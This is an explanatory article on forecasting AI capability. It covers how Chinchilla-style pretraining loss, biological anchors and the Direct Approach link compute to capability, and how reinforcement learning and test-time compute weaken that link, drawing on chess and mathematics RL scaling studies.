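# Reinforcement learning, test-time compute and the link between pretraining loss and AI capability

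## How forecasts tied capability to pretraining, and what reasoning models changed

Large language models first learn by predicting text. In this stage, called pretraining, a developer splits web pages, books and computer code into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Pretraining loss is the model's average error at this task on held-out text, which it did not see in training. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If that probability was one half, the error is 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If it was one in a hundred, the error is 4.6 nats.

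Forecasters care about pretraining loss because it falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computation for pretraining. Forecasters who also know what a model with a given loss can do can predict capability from the amount of computation and, with a guess at how much developers will use in future, estimate when models will reach a given capability. Some influential forecasts of AI progress rely on such a link between loss and capability. Since late 2024, however, developers have also made models more capable in two ways that pretraining loss does not reflect. They train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and they let the finished models compute for longer before answering.

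### From compute to loss

The usual form of the curve comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one equation to the resulting losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text, meaning the uncertainty about the next word that remains even after the best possible prediction from the preceding text. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by a finite amount of training. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. People usually call the equation the Chinchilla law, after the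 model the team built to test its findings.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which makes the size term about 0.08 and the data term about 0.16. Adding these to 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94 nats per token. Since e^1.94 is about 7, a model with that loss is on average as uncertain about the next token as if there were seven equally likely options. For an ideal predictor, with a loss of 1.69, the equivalent number of options is between five and six.

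The same two numbers determine how much compute the training run uses. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. Total compute is therefore C ≈ 6ND, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), or about 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Gopher, an earlier model, used a similar amount of compute with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. The loss equation gives it a loss of 1.99, about 0.06 nats higher than Chinchilla's. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tests and scored 67.5 percent on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects), an improvement of more than 7 percent over Gopher.

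The loss a given compute budget achieves depends on how it is split between parameters and training tokens, and the law can be used to calculate the best split. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, which for Chinchilla meant 20 tokens per parameter. With the best split, their constants imply that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the gap between the loss L and its lower limit E by about 30 percent.

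### From loss to capability

A loss of 1.94 does not show whether a model will pass an exam or repair a program. Forecasting capability from compute therefore takes two steps, from compute to loss and from loss to capability, and the second is less exact. *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, notes that scaling laws predict loss but do not directly predict performance on tasks. Epoch AI's researchers found that overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, another large collection of test tasks, rise with scale along a fairly smooth S-curve. Individual tasks were harder to predict, though predictions based on compute were still more accurate than a simple average for each task.

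Some researchers predict benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget, without first predicting loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), at Apple, modelled the logarithm of benchmark accuracy as a power law in the training budget, for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. In their tests, this method extrapolated better than the two-stage procedure, in which the errors of each stage compound. But when a direct prediction is wrong, the forecaster cannot tell whether the training run reached a worse loss than expected or whether a model with the expected loss had unexpected abilities.

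### Biological anchors: compute straight to capability

The biological anchors model forecasts AI progress without using loss. Ajeya Cotra announced it in *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020, warning that its particular estimates were "very much in flux". Cotra asked in which year a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

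According to Epoch AI's 2022 guide to Cotra's report, Cotra treats the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. She then uses an estimate of that amount as a proxy for the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. It is hard to decide what to count, so she spreads the probability over six answers.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
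|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network running on as much computation as a brain, with a horizon of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with a horizon of a thousand to a million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
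| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with a horizon of a million to a billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The horizon is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. It is measured in subjective seconds, each being the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra regarded the horizon as the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast. The last 10 percent of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

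In the other half of the model, Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. While all these trends continue, the effective compute available for training grows about 10,000-fold per decade. Moving from the short-horizon anchor to the medium-horizon one, which requires 300 times as much compute, therefore delays the arrival of transformative AI by only about six years. The combined distribution gave a probability of roughly 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100, and Cotra used 2050 as a rounded median.

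That result ties capability to a threshold in FLOP, and pretraining loss plays no role in it. A scaling law does help determine how much data the neural network anchors require. Better methods matter only by lowering the threshold, an idea that developed into "effective compute" in later models.

### The Direct Approach: reading the loss

In 2023 researchers at Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, a forecast that uses loss to link compute to capability. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes it as similar to Cotra's model, but with scaling laws in place of the biological anchors. The forecast uses writing a scientific paper as the task that represents transformative ability. Its central assumption is that a model is as competent as a human expert if a judge cannot tell their papers apart.

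L − E, the gap between a model's loss and that of an ideal predictor, measures how quickly an ideal judge could tell that a person, rather than the model, wrote a text. This judge knows how probable every next token is when a person writes and when the model writes. The judge reads a human text without knowing its origin, starts at even odds, and after each token multiplies the odds that a person wrote it by the ratio of the human probability to the model's. On average, each token adds L − E nats to the logarithm of those odds. To be 90 percent sure, the judge needs odds of nine to one, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. For Chinchilla, L − E is about 0.25, so the judge needs roughly 2.2/0.25, or nine tokens, which is less than a sentence.

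Real judges are slower than a perfect reasoner, so the model multiplies the token count by a slowdown factor. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* illustrates the idea with chess. If a perfect reasoner would need 25 moves to recognise a program's play, a grandmaster who is ten times slower would need 250. Most games end in under 100 moves, so in practice the program passes for human. For text, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a median slowdown of 53, which Epoch AI took from an internal poll and describes as perhaps the most subjective of the model's inputs. With that factor, Chinchilla's nine tokens become about 470, or a few paragraphs.

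The forecast works backwards from a length of text to the compute required. An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. For a human judge to need that many, a perfect judge must need about 105, so L − E must fall to 2.2/105, or 0.021 nats. With the best split of Chinchilla's compute budget, L − E is about 0.24, so it has to shrink more than elevenfold. It shrinks by 30 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, so the model would need almost seven orders of magnitude more, or about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP in total. Doubling the chosen text length multiplies the required compute by about ninety.

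Epoch AI used ranges instead of single values, including an 80 percent interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the length that a model must sustain. It compared the resulting requirement with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms much like Cotra's. With its published defaults, the model gives a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2029. These dates change easily, and other write-ups of the same model give medians of 2033 (Convergence Analysis) and 2036 (*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*). Epoch AI revised its inputs for investment and algorithmic progress in October 2023.

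Epoch AI calls its compute requirement a soft upper bound because someone might find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than training models to imitate people. A model must be competent if nobody can tell its text from an expert's, but it can also be competent without writing like an expert, just as a chess program can beat every grandmaster with moves that no grandmaster would play. Reinforcement learning can make a model more competent without making its text harder to tell from an expert's.

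### Training on attempts and computing for longer

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. Developers then put it through post-training, which once served mainly to make it helpful in conversation. Reinforcement learning (RL) here means a kind of post-training in which the model learns from its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. In *Lecture 5* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert uses the example of adding up all the prime numbers below 20. The model writes out a solution, a program extracts the final answer, and the attempt gets a reward of 1 if that answer is 77. For a programming problem, the program checks whether the model's code passes its tests. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

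*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the objectives of pretraining and RL in similar notation. Pretraining maximises the sum of log P(next token | preceding tokens) over existing text. RL maximises the expected reward, E[r(o, a)], where a is the known answer and o is an output the model produced. Human text enters the RL objective only through the questions.

When developers applied this training at scale, models learned to write a long chain of thought, the working that comes before an answer. One such model was R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to an Epoch AI introduction to such systems, R1's reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. The model learned to write long working because this raised its success rate. Earlier models such as the original GPT-4 could also write out their steps, but telling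 them to think for longer soon stopped helping. Language models trained with RL to reason at length before they answer are now called reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was the first to become widely known.

Reinforcement learning (RL) added little to the cost of early reasoning models. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about $1 million for the RL phase of R1, when leading developers often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model. RL compute is also harder to estimate than pretraining compute, for which the 6ND formula is used, because the model has to generate all the attempts it learns from. For Olmo 3, an openly documented reasoning model, Lambert reports that generating text took 5 to 14 times as much computation as the training updates.

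Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation a model does when people use it. Generating a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a hundred times what it would use for a 100-token reply. The extra compute can raise scores considerably. Dong and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating R1's outputs. On MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, it scored 48.4 percent when it answered directly and 68.9 percent when it reasoned first. Because the parameters were the same both times, no measure of the model's training, including its loss, could account for the 20-point difference.

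A developer can also spend test-time compute on repeated attempts, and two measures keep track of what that achieves. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is. If a tester draws n attempts at a problem and finds c of them correct, the standard estimate, which Lambert gives, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With ten attempts of which two are correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The higher figure has practical value only if something can pick out the right attempt, such as a test suite or a proof checker. In other settings pass@1 is closer to what a user gets.

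Pass@k at large k is also a rough measure of coverage, the probability a model gives to good answers. RL can raise pass@1 by making rare successes common, with little change in coverage. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports such a pattern, in which base models catch up with their RL-trained versions once k reaches the tens or hundreds.

### Why the loss of an RL-trained model is no guide

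Forecasters cannot simply measure the loss of a finished reasoning model and predict capability from it as before, because RL changes what the model is trained to predict. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for suitable forms of RL, each update is mathematically the same kind of fitting as in pretraining, except that the model fits its own correct attempts instead of a corpus of text. Improving the fit to one target can easily worsen the fit to the other.

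RL can improve a model's accuracy while increasing its loss on web text. Suppose that, wherever a certain question occurs on the web, the answer that follows is right 60 percent of the time and wrong in one particular way the other 40 percent. The best possible predictor of web text gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and its average loss at that point is 0.67 nats. If RL then raises the probability of the right answer to 0.99, accuracy on the question rises from 60 to 99 percent. The average loss at that point also rises, to 1.85 nats, because the model now gives almost no probability to a mistake that people often make.

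Measurements on real models also show that loss stops tracking skill after pretraining, though most come from an older kind of RL. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) studied models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward reflects human preference rather than a checked answer. Across nine collections of text, these models predicted the next token consistently worse than the base models they were built from, even on chat data similar to their training data. Further training on each collection did not close the gap, so a change of style was not merely hiding the ability.

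The evidence for reasoning models is thinner. Dong and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with its base model, Qwen2.5-14B, on text from mathematics competitions. On the easiest of three sets of tokens, the base model predicted the next token correctly 41.9 percent of the time and the reasoning model 41.6 percent. The differences on the harder sets were similarly small. This shows that a model can learn to reason with almost no change in how well it predicts text. However, this model learned to reason by imitation, without RL of its own, so the comparison cannot show how RL affects prediction.

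Whether RL makes a model worse at next-token prediction depends on the reward. In the same work, Dong and colleagues rewarded a model for predicting the correct next token after reasoning, and its accuracy on the easiest set rose to 45.1 percent. Developers can also mix ordinary text into the RL stage, and Song and colleagues describe the resulting trade-offs among accuracy, coverage and the retention of earlier abilities.

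A forecast of capability from loss therefore has to start from the base model, whose loss is still the quantity the Chinchilla law describes. That loss is fixed before RL begins, so it doesn't reflect how much RL or test-time compute a developer adds afterwards. It may also miss differences between base models. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work in which coverage, rather than loss alone, influences what post-training can achieve, so two base models with the same loss may not be equally good starting points.

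### Four meanings of a broken bridge

Claims that reasoning models have "broken" the link between pretraining and capability can mean different things, and each meaning requires a different change to the old forecasting rule. Here L is the base model's loss and f(L) is the score that the rule predicts from it.

The least disruptive possibility for forecasts is that every model gains the same amount from RL and longer reasoning, so the score becomes f(L) + c. Forecasters can then still predict scores from pretraining loss, after estimating c from a few recent models. Forecast dates move earlier once, and the value of further pretraining stays the same. Whether the shift looks constant depends partly on the scale, since a model at 95 percent on a test cannot gain another 20 points. The claim of a constant shift therefore makes most sense on scales without a ceiling.

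Alternatively, the size of the gain may depend on the base model, making c a function of L. If better base models gain more, pretraining is worth more than the old rule implied, and a forecast that adds a constant will underestimate capability by more with each generation. If they gain less, RL partly substitutes for pretraining, and the same forecast will overestimate capability. Controlled experiments give some support to both possibilities. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that RL produces gains faster after longer pretraining, whereas *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports smaller gains where pretraining had already covered much of the material. In either case, pretraining loss can still be used to forecast capability if someone measures how c varies with L.

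A reversal, where a model with worse base loss ends up more capable than one with better base loss, is more serious because no rule in which capability always rises as loss falls can rank the two correctly. If the weaker base model received much more RL or reasoned for much longer, the old rule lacks a variable, and adding RL and test-time compute may restore the order. If both models received the same treatment and the order still flips, loss is a poor summary of the base model's potential. Comparing the finished models' losses on web text doesn't settle either case, for the reason the made-up question above illustrates.

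The remaining possibility concerns the link from compute to loss. The Chinchilla split gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers increasingly have other aims. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run. Long chains of thought and repeated attempts strengthen that motive, since larger models need more compute for every token they generate. If a developer spends Chinchilla's budget on a model with 8 billion parameters and about 12 trillion tokens, the original constants give a loss of 1.95. That is only about 0.02 nats worse than Chinchilla's, and generating each token takes about a ninth of the compute. With the best split, however, the developer could have reached the same loss using only a little over half the training compute. A forecaster who assumes the best split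 will therefore predict too low a loss from the budget. The error grows if the reported budget includes RL, which was never meant to lower the loss on ordinary text. A forecaster who measures the base model's loss directly avoids both mistakes, and may find that the link from loss to capability still holds.

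## Experiments that vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together

Measuring how the gain from RL depends on the base model requires many base models that differ only in their pretraining, each given varying amounts of RL. This would be far too expensive with full-size language models, so Shen and colleagues trained models on chess instead of language. Their study is the most direct measurement of how pretraining loss and RL compute jointly determine a score, and experiments on language models give some idea of how well its results apply there.

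### A small copy of language-model training

The chess models read games as text. Four tokens encode each move: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches and a flag for special cases such as check or castling. The vocabulary has 81 tokens. In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token in games people played on the website Lichess in 2022. Shen and colleagues trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens, and measured pretraining loss on held-out games.

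The models then underwent supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they learned to imitate worked examples. Each example contained a chess puzzle, several possible continuations written out one after another, and then the best line of play. The continuations serve as a chain of thought written in moves instead of words. In the RL stage, the models attempted new puzzles and earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

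Shen and colleagues ran RL on 36 of these pretrained models. The models came in four sizes between 20 million and 680 million parameters, and their amounts of pretraining varied widely. All went through the same SFT, so any differences after RL come from pretraining, RL compute or chance.

### A law with two inputs

In each run, pass@1 rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute. Such a line has a height and a slope, and Shen and colleagues looked for properties of the base model that would predict each. They arrived at this law:

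R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the compute spent on RL, about ten operations per parameter for every token in the model's attempts. These are the usual two for generating and six for training, plus two for running a frozen reference copy of the model, which limits how far training can drift. C_ref is a fixed reference level of 10²⁰ FLOP. When C_RL equals C_ref, the bracket is zero, so f(L) is the score the law predicts for a model with loss L after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL.

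The function f falls as loss rises. With the published constants it is

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L)

so lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 nats per token raises the predicted score from 24 to 43 percent. The best possible predictor of these games would have a loss of about 0.41, according to the fitted scaling law for chess, so f can't rise much beyond 68 percent however long pretraining continues.

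The slope g is how much the score rises each time RL compute grows tenfold. It increases with the logarithms of both the pretraining token count T and the parameter count N, but T matters more. When Shen and colleagues refitted the law with one model size left out at a time, a tenfold increase in tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the slope, while a tenfold increase in parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points. Across the 36 runs, the correlation between the slope and the logarithm of the token count was 0.84.

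Suppose two copies of one base model, with a loss of 0.456, for which f is about 40 percent, get different amounts of RL: 10¹⁸ FLOP for the first and 10²⁰ for the second. If the slope is 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in RL compute (an invented figure, chosen for easy arithmetic), the law predicts 30 percent for the first copy and 40 percent for the second. The old forecasting rule uses only the loss, so it predicts the same score for both.

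A third model with a worse loss of 0.47, the same slope and 10²⁰ FLOP of RL has a predicted score of 34 percent, so it would beat the first copy even though it predicts human games less well. Adding RL compute as a second input accounts for this reversal. Strictly, the forecaster also needs N and T, because two models can reach the same loss with different mixtures of size and data and then improve at different rates.

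### How well loss predicts the score after RL

RL made scores easier to predict from loss. Shen and colleagues ranked the models by loss and by score at several levels of RL compute. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if models that predicted games better always scored higher, rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰. Loss explained about 70 percent of the variance in scores after SFT alone, before any RL, compared with 98 percent at the reference level of RL compute.

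The figure of 0.99 describes points on the fitted lines. Even a 50-million-parameter model that trained for 5,000 steps, the longest run in the study, and always wrote the longest permitted response would have used less than 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the smaller models' scores at 10²⁰ FLOP are extrapolations.

Predicting measured scores is a harder test. Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time, refitted the law to the other 35 and predicted the curve of the omitted run. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they supplied the model's measured loss and 1.9 points when they estimated the loss from the model's size and token count, so about half of the error in the second case came from estimating the loss. When they left out every 680-million-parameter model and predicted those runs from smaller ones, the typical error grew to 4.8 points. The largest remaining models had 200 million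 parameters, so this was a modest extrapolation by the standards of AI forecasting.

To see whether the pattern extends to language, Shen and colleagues pretrained a model with about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text. They took 14 checkpoints (saved copies) between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, finished training each one with a short extra phase, and then gave them all the same SFT and RL on mathematics problems. Checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster. Scores also tracked loss more closely as RL compute grew.

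This is encouraging for forecasters, but the mathematics test cannot separate the effects of loss and data, the two inputs that matter in the law. All its checkpoints come from a single training run of one model, so those with lower loss had also seen more tokens. Only the chess experiment, which used four model sizes, can separate the two effects.

### What RL changed in the chess models

Chess positions have few legal moves, so Shen and colleagues could measure how RL shifted probability among them. For each puzzle, they estimated the probability that a 50-million-parameter model would choose each legal move before and after RL, averaging over 128 sampled chains of thought.

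Increased confidence in the moves that the model already favoured accounted for only 17 percent of the difference between its probabilities before and after 750 steps of RL. This was estimated by raising each of the old probabilities to the same power, then rescaling them to add up to 1. A power greater than 1 raises the probabilities of favoured moves and lowers the rest, and the power that best fit the change was 1.35.

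Shen and colleagues found that RL changed the model's move probabilities in three main ways. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the model's top three already, and RL made it more likely. On hard puzzles, RL more often lifted a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5 percent. But it was also more common on hard puzzles for the correct move to stay outside the top three while RL strengthened the wrong move that the model had preferred from the start. Researchers disagree about whether a correct move that was nearly absent before RL counts as a new ability.

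These opposing changes help explain why RL raised pass@1 in every run but did little for pass@16. In the larger models, pass@16 stayed almost flat during RL and sometimes fell slightly, while further pretraining continued to raise it. The law above describes pass@1. When a program can check many attempts and keep the best, the chess results suggest giving pretraining more weight and RL less.

### Ceilings on RL

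A straight line on a logarithmic scale cannot continue for ever, since no model can solve more than 100 percent of the puzzles. Shen and colleagues treat their line as an approximation to the middle part of an S-shaped curve proposed by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the score the model approaches with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

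Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) to fit such curves, mainly for a model with 8 billion parameters learning mathematics. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the scores on 1,000 held-out problems over the next 50,000. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and repeated runs of a smaller experiment suggested a margin of error of about 0.02. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, the ceiling was 0.710, and Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

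Predicting the result of doubling the compute was easier than it sounds, because little improvement remained. With the published constants (C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours and B = 1.70), the 8-billion-parameter model had already made 93 percent of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98 percent after 100,000. The choice of formula still made a large difference. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual formula in pretraining research, to almost the same data, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem.

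The ceiling also depends on how a developer does RL. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 just by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. Some methods that did better with little compute fell behind with more. None of these changes would affect the base model's loss.

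Pretraining affects the ceiling too. Shen and colleagues could estimate ceilings only for their 20-million-parameter chess models, because only those had long enough RL runs. The ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and pretraining loss explained 90 percent of the variation. Khatri and colleagues fitted each curve to one fixed base model and left for future work a law that covers different amounts of pretraining compute.

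The main weakness of all these curves for forecasting is their short range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with the straight line and found that both fitted the data almost perfectly. Extrapolations were reliable up to twice the fitted compute in mathematics, but more erratic in coding and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a harder test, comparing predictions with results at ten times the compute. Forecasts of AI progress often extrapolate over several orders of magnitude, where a straight line and a curve that flattens give very different predictions.

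### Larger models learn faster, up to a point

The chess models in the RL experiments had at most 680 million parameters. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider range of sizes by using existing models. They applied RL to seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained the models on more than 50,000 mathematics problems and measured the share of 500 held-out problems that each model got wrong.

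In their fit, the logarithm of this error rate falls in a straight line as the logarithm of RL compute rises:

log(error rate) = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

E(N) sets the starting height for a model of size N, and k(N) is its learning efficiency. If k were 0.1, for instance, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about a fifth of the remaining errors. Larger models had higher values of k, but the advantage levelled off:

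k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

A model with N₀ parameters learns at half the maximum efficiency K_max, and making a model much larger than N₀ adds little efficiency. In the experiments, the gains shrank noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. Because larger models also use more compute per token, the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one at equal RL compute. Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to the models with up to 32 billion parameters, and it predicted the largest model's efficiency well.

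In the chess law, the slope keeps rising with every tenfold increase in N or T, so better base models gain increasingly more from the same amount of RL. Tan and colleagues' formula implies that this advantage stops growing once models are large enough. Extrapolating the chess slope to the size of today's leading models could therefore overestimate how much pretraining increases the gains from RL. However, the two studies measure progress differently, one in percentage points gained and the other in the proportion of errors removed.

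Tan and colleagues' formula is also doubtful for very long RL runs. It lets the error rate fall towards zero, which implies that every model would reach a perfect score with enough RL. Khatri and colleagues rejected a power law of the same shape, with a ceiling of 1.0, after one of their runs flattened out near 0.65. The formula seems most reliable for the steep part of training.

RL on mathematics also did little for other subjects. Tan and colleagues saw steady improvement on mathematics tests, from school problems to competition problems, but only marginal gains in programming and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A forecast that uses RL compute as a second input therefore needs to account for what the RL trained, because the amount of RL compute may be informative about only one subject, while pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text on many.

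### When more pretraining stops helping

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) found that extra pretraining stopped raising the level that models reached after RL while it was still lowering their loss. If loss set that level, the benefit should have continued for as long as the loss fell. The team trained more than 100 language models from scratch, mostly with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters. They used general web text first, then mostly mathematical text, and then SFT and RL on mathematics problems.

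Gains from general pretraining became small at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, or four to eight times the Chinchilla ratio. After SFT, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy by majority vote among 16 answers rose from 8 percent with 20 billion pretraining tokens to 15 percent with 80 billion, but only to 17 percent with 320 billion. RL then added a fairly steady amount to accuracy, which did not grow with pretraining beyond 80 billion tokens. On tests outside mathematics, some scores fell after 160 billion tokens.

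Shen and colleagues' explanation would preserve the link with loss. At a fixed model size, loss improves more and more slowly as tokens accumulate, so scores after RL should flatten as well. The Chinchilla constants suggest that this explains only part of the flattening. For a 1-billion-parameter model, they imply that loss falls by 0.17 nats between 20 billion and 80 billion tokens, and by a further 0.12 nats between 80 billion and 320 billion. The second improvement in loss is about two-thirds as large as the first, but the second improvement in accuracy was less than a third as large as the first.

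Comparing Qi and colleagues' results with the losses implied by the Chinchilla constants reveals another irregularity. The scores in the table are for one answer per mathematics problem.

| Parameters | General pretraining tokens | Implied loss | Score after SFT | Score after SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 2.41 | 12.1% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 2.34 | 12.8% | 17.5% |
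| 1 billion | 320 billion | 2.29 | 14.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 2.27 | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 2.21 | 22.0% | 27.8% |

The model with the lowest implied loss has the highest score, which is consistent with the chess law. But the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion tokens has the second-lowest implied loss and the lowest score, both before and after RL. It gained 4.4 points from RL, while the smaller model trained on four times as many tokens gained 6.0. This difference fits the finding in chess that the amount of data affects how fast a model improves more than its size does.

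The losses in the table are rough estimates, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their constants to other text and the calculation ignores the 50 billion tokens of later, mostly mathematical training that each model received. One odd result could also be an accident of a single training run. Still, the same laboratory trained these models on the same data with the same recipe, so if loss captured everything that matters about a base model, it should have ranked them better.

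Qi and colleagues give another example of models that score alike before fine-tuning but differ after it. They compared a model from a complete 40-billion-token training run with a checkpoint taken at 40 billion tokens from a longer run. The two scored 49.4 and 49.1 percent on tests of next-token prediction. After the same SFT, the first model solved 18 percent of the easiest competition problems in at least one of 16 attempts, and the second solved 9 percent. The checkpoint had missed the last phase of training, in which developers gradually reduce the size of the parameter adjustments. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem in their mathematics test by giving every checkpoint such a phase.

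### How much of the budget should go to RL

On a fixed budget, doing more RL leaves less for lowering the pretraining loss. Shen and colleagues used their law to search for the best split between pretraining and RL at each total budget. At small budgets, nearly everything should go into pretraining, because RL achieves little with a weak base model. The best share for RL then grows with the budget. It is about 20 percent when the best model size is 50 million parameters and about 28 percent when it is 680 million. In the measured runs of the 20-million-parameter model, the RL share of the best runs also rose with the budget, from 5 to 32 percent.

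If the trend continued, forecasts based on pretraining would miss a growing part of what developers spend. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, give a reason to doubt that the trend must continue. Instead of a language model, they studied a system simple enough to analyse mathematically. In pretraining, the system learns from unlabelled data which features of its input are worth keeping. It then learns to make a series of yes-or-no decisions from those features. SFT corrects each decision separately, although some corrections are wrong. RL rewards the system only when every decision is right.

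That rule makes RL slow to start. With six decisions and a 50 percent chance of getting each one right, the system earns a reward in fewer than 2 percent of attempts. At 90 percent accuracy per decision, that rises to 53 percent. Doing SFT first avoids this slow start, and Patel and colleagues found that longer SFT also improves the final performance after RL.

The optimal split of compute among pretraining, SFT and RL always gave pretraining the most. As the total budget grew, RL's share first rose and then fell, with SFT taking more of the compute left after pretraining. In this model, better pretraining favours RL, while a larger budget for fine-tuning favours SFT, so the direction of the trend depends on which effect is stronger. It also depends on how many errors the worked examples contain, since more errors shift compute from SFT to RL.

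The two results conflict less than they appear to. Shen and colleagues kept SFT fixed, so any compute not used for pretraining went to RL, and their experiment could not have found a shift from RL to SFT. Patel and colleagues count compute but not the cost of obtaining good worked examples, which can be scarce and expensive. Including that cost would make SFT less attractive and might delay or eliminate the fall in RL's share. Their system also has a single layer at each stage and keeps its pretrained features frozen during fine-tuning, whereas developers of language models usually adjust the whole model.

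Neither study gives a percentage that can be used to forecast real systems. Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute of R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek's R1, at 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute, far below the best share in chess. But the score predicted by the chess law hardly changes near the best share, so developers with quite different RL shares could end up with similar models.

### From one laboratory to many

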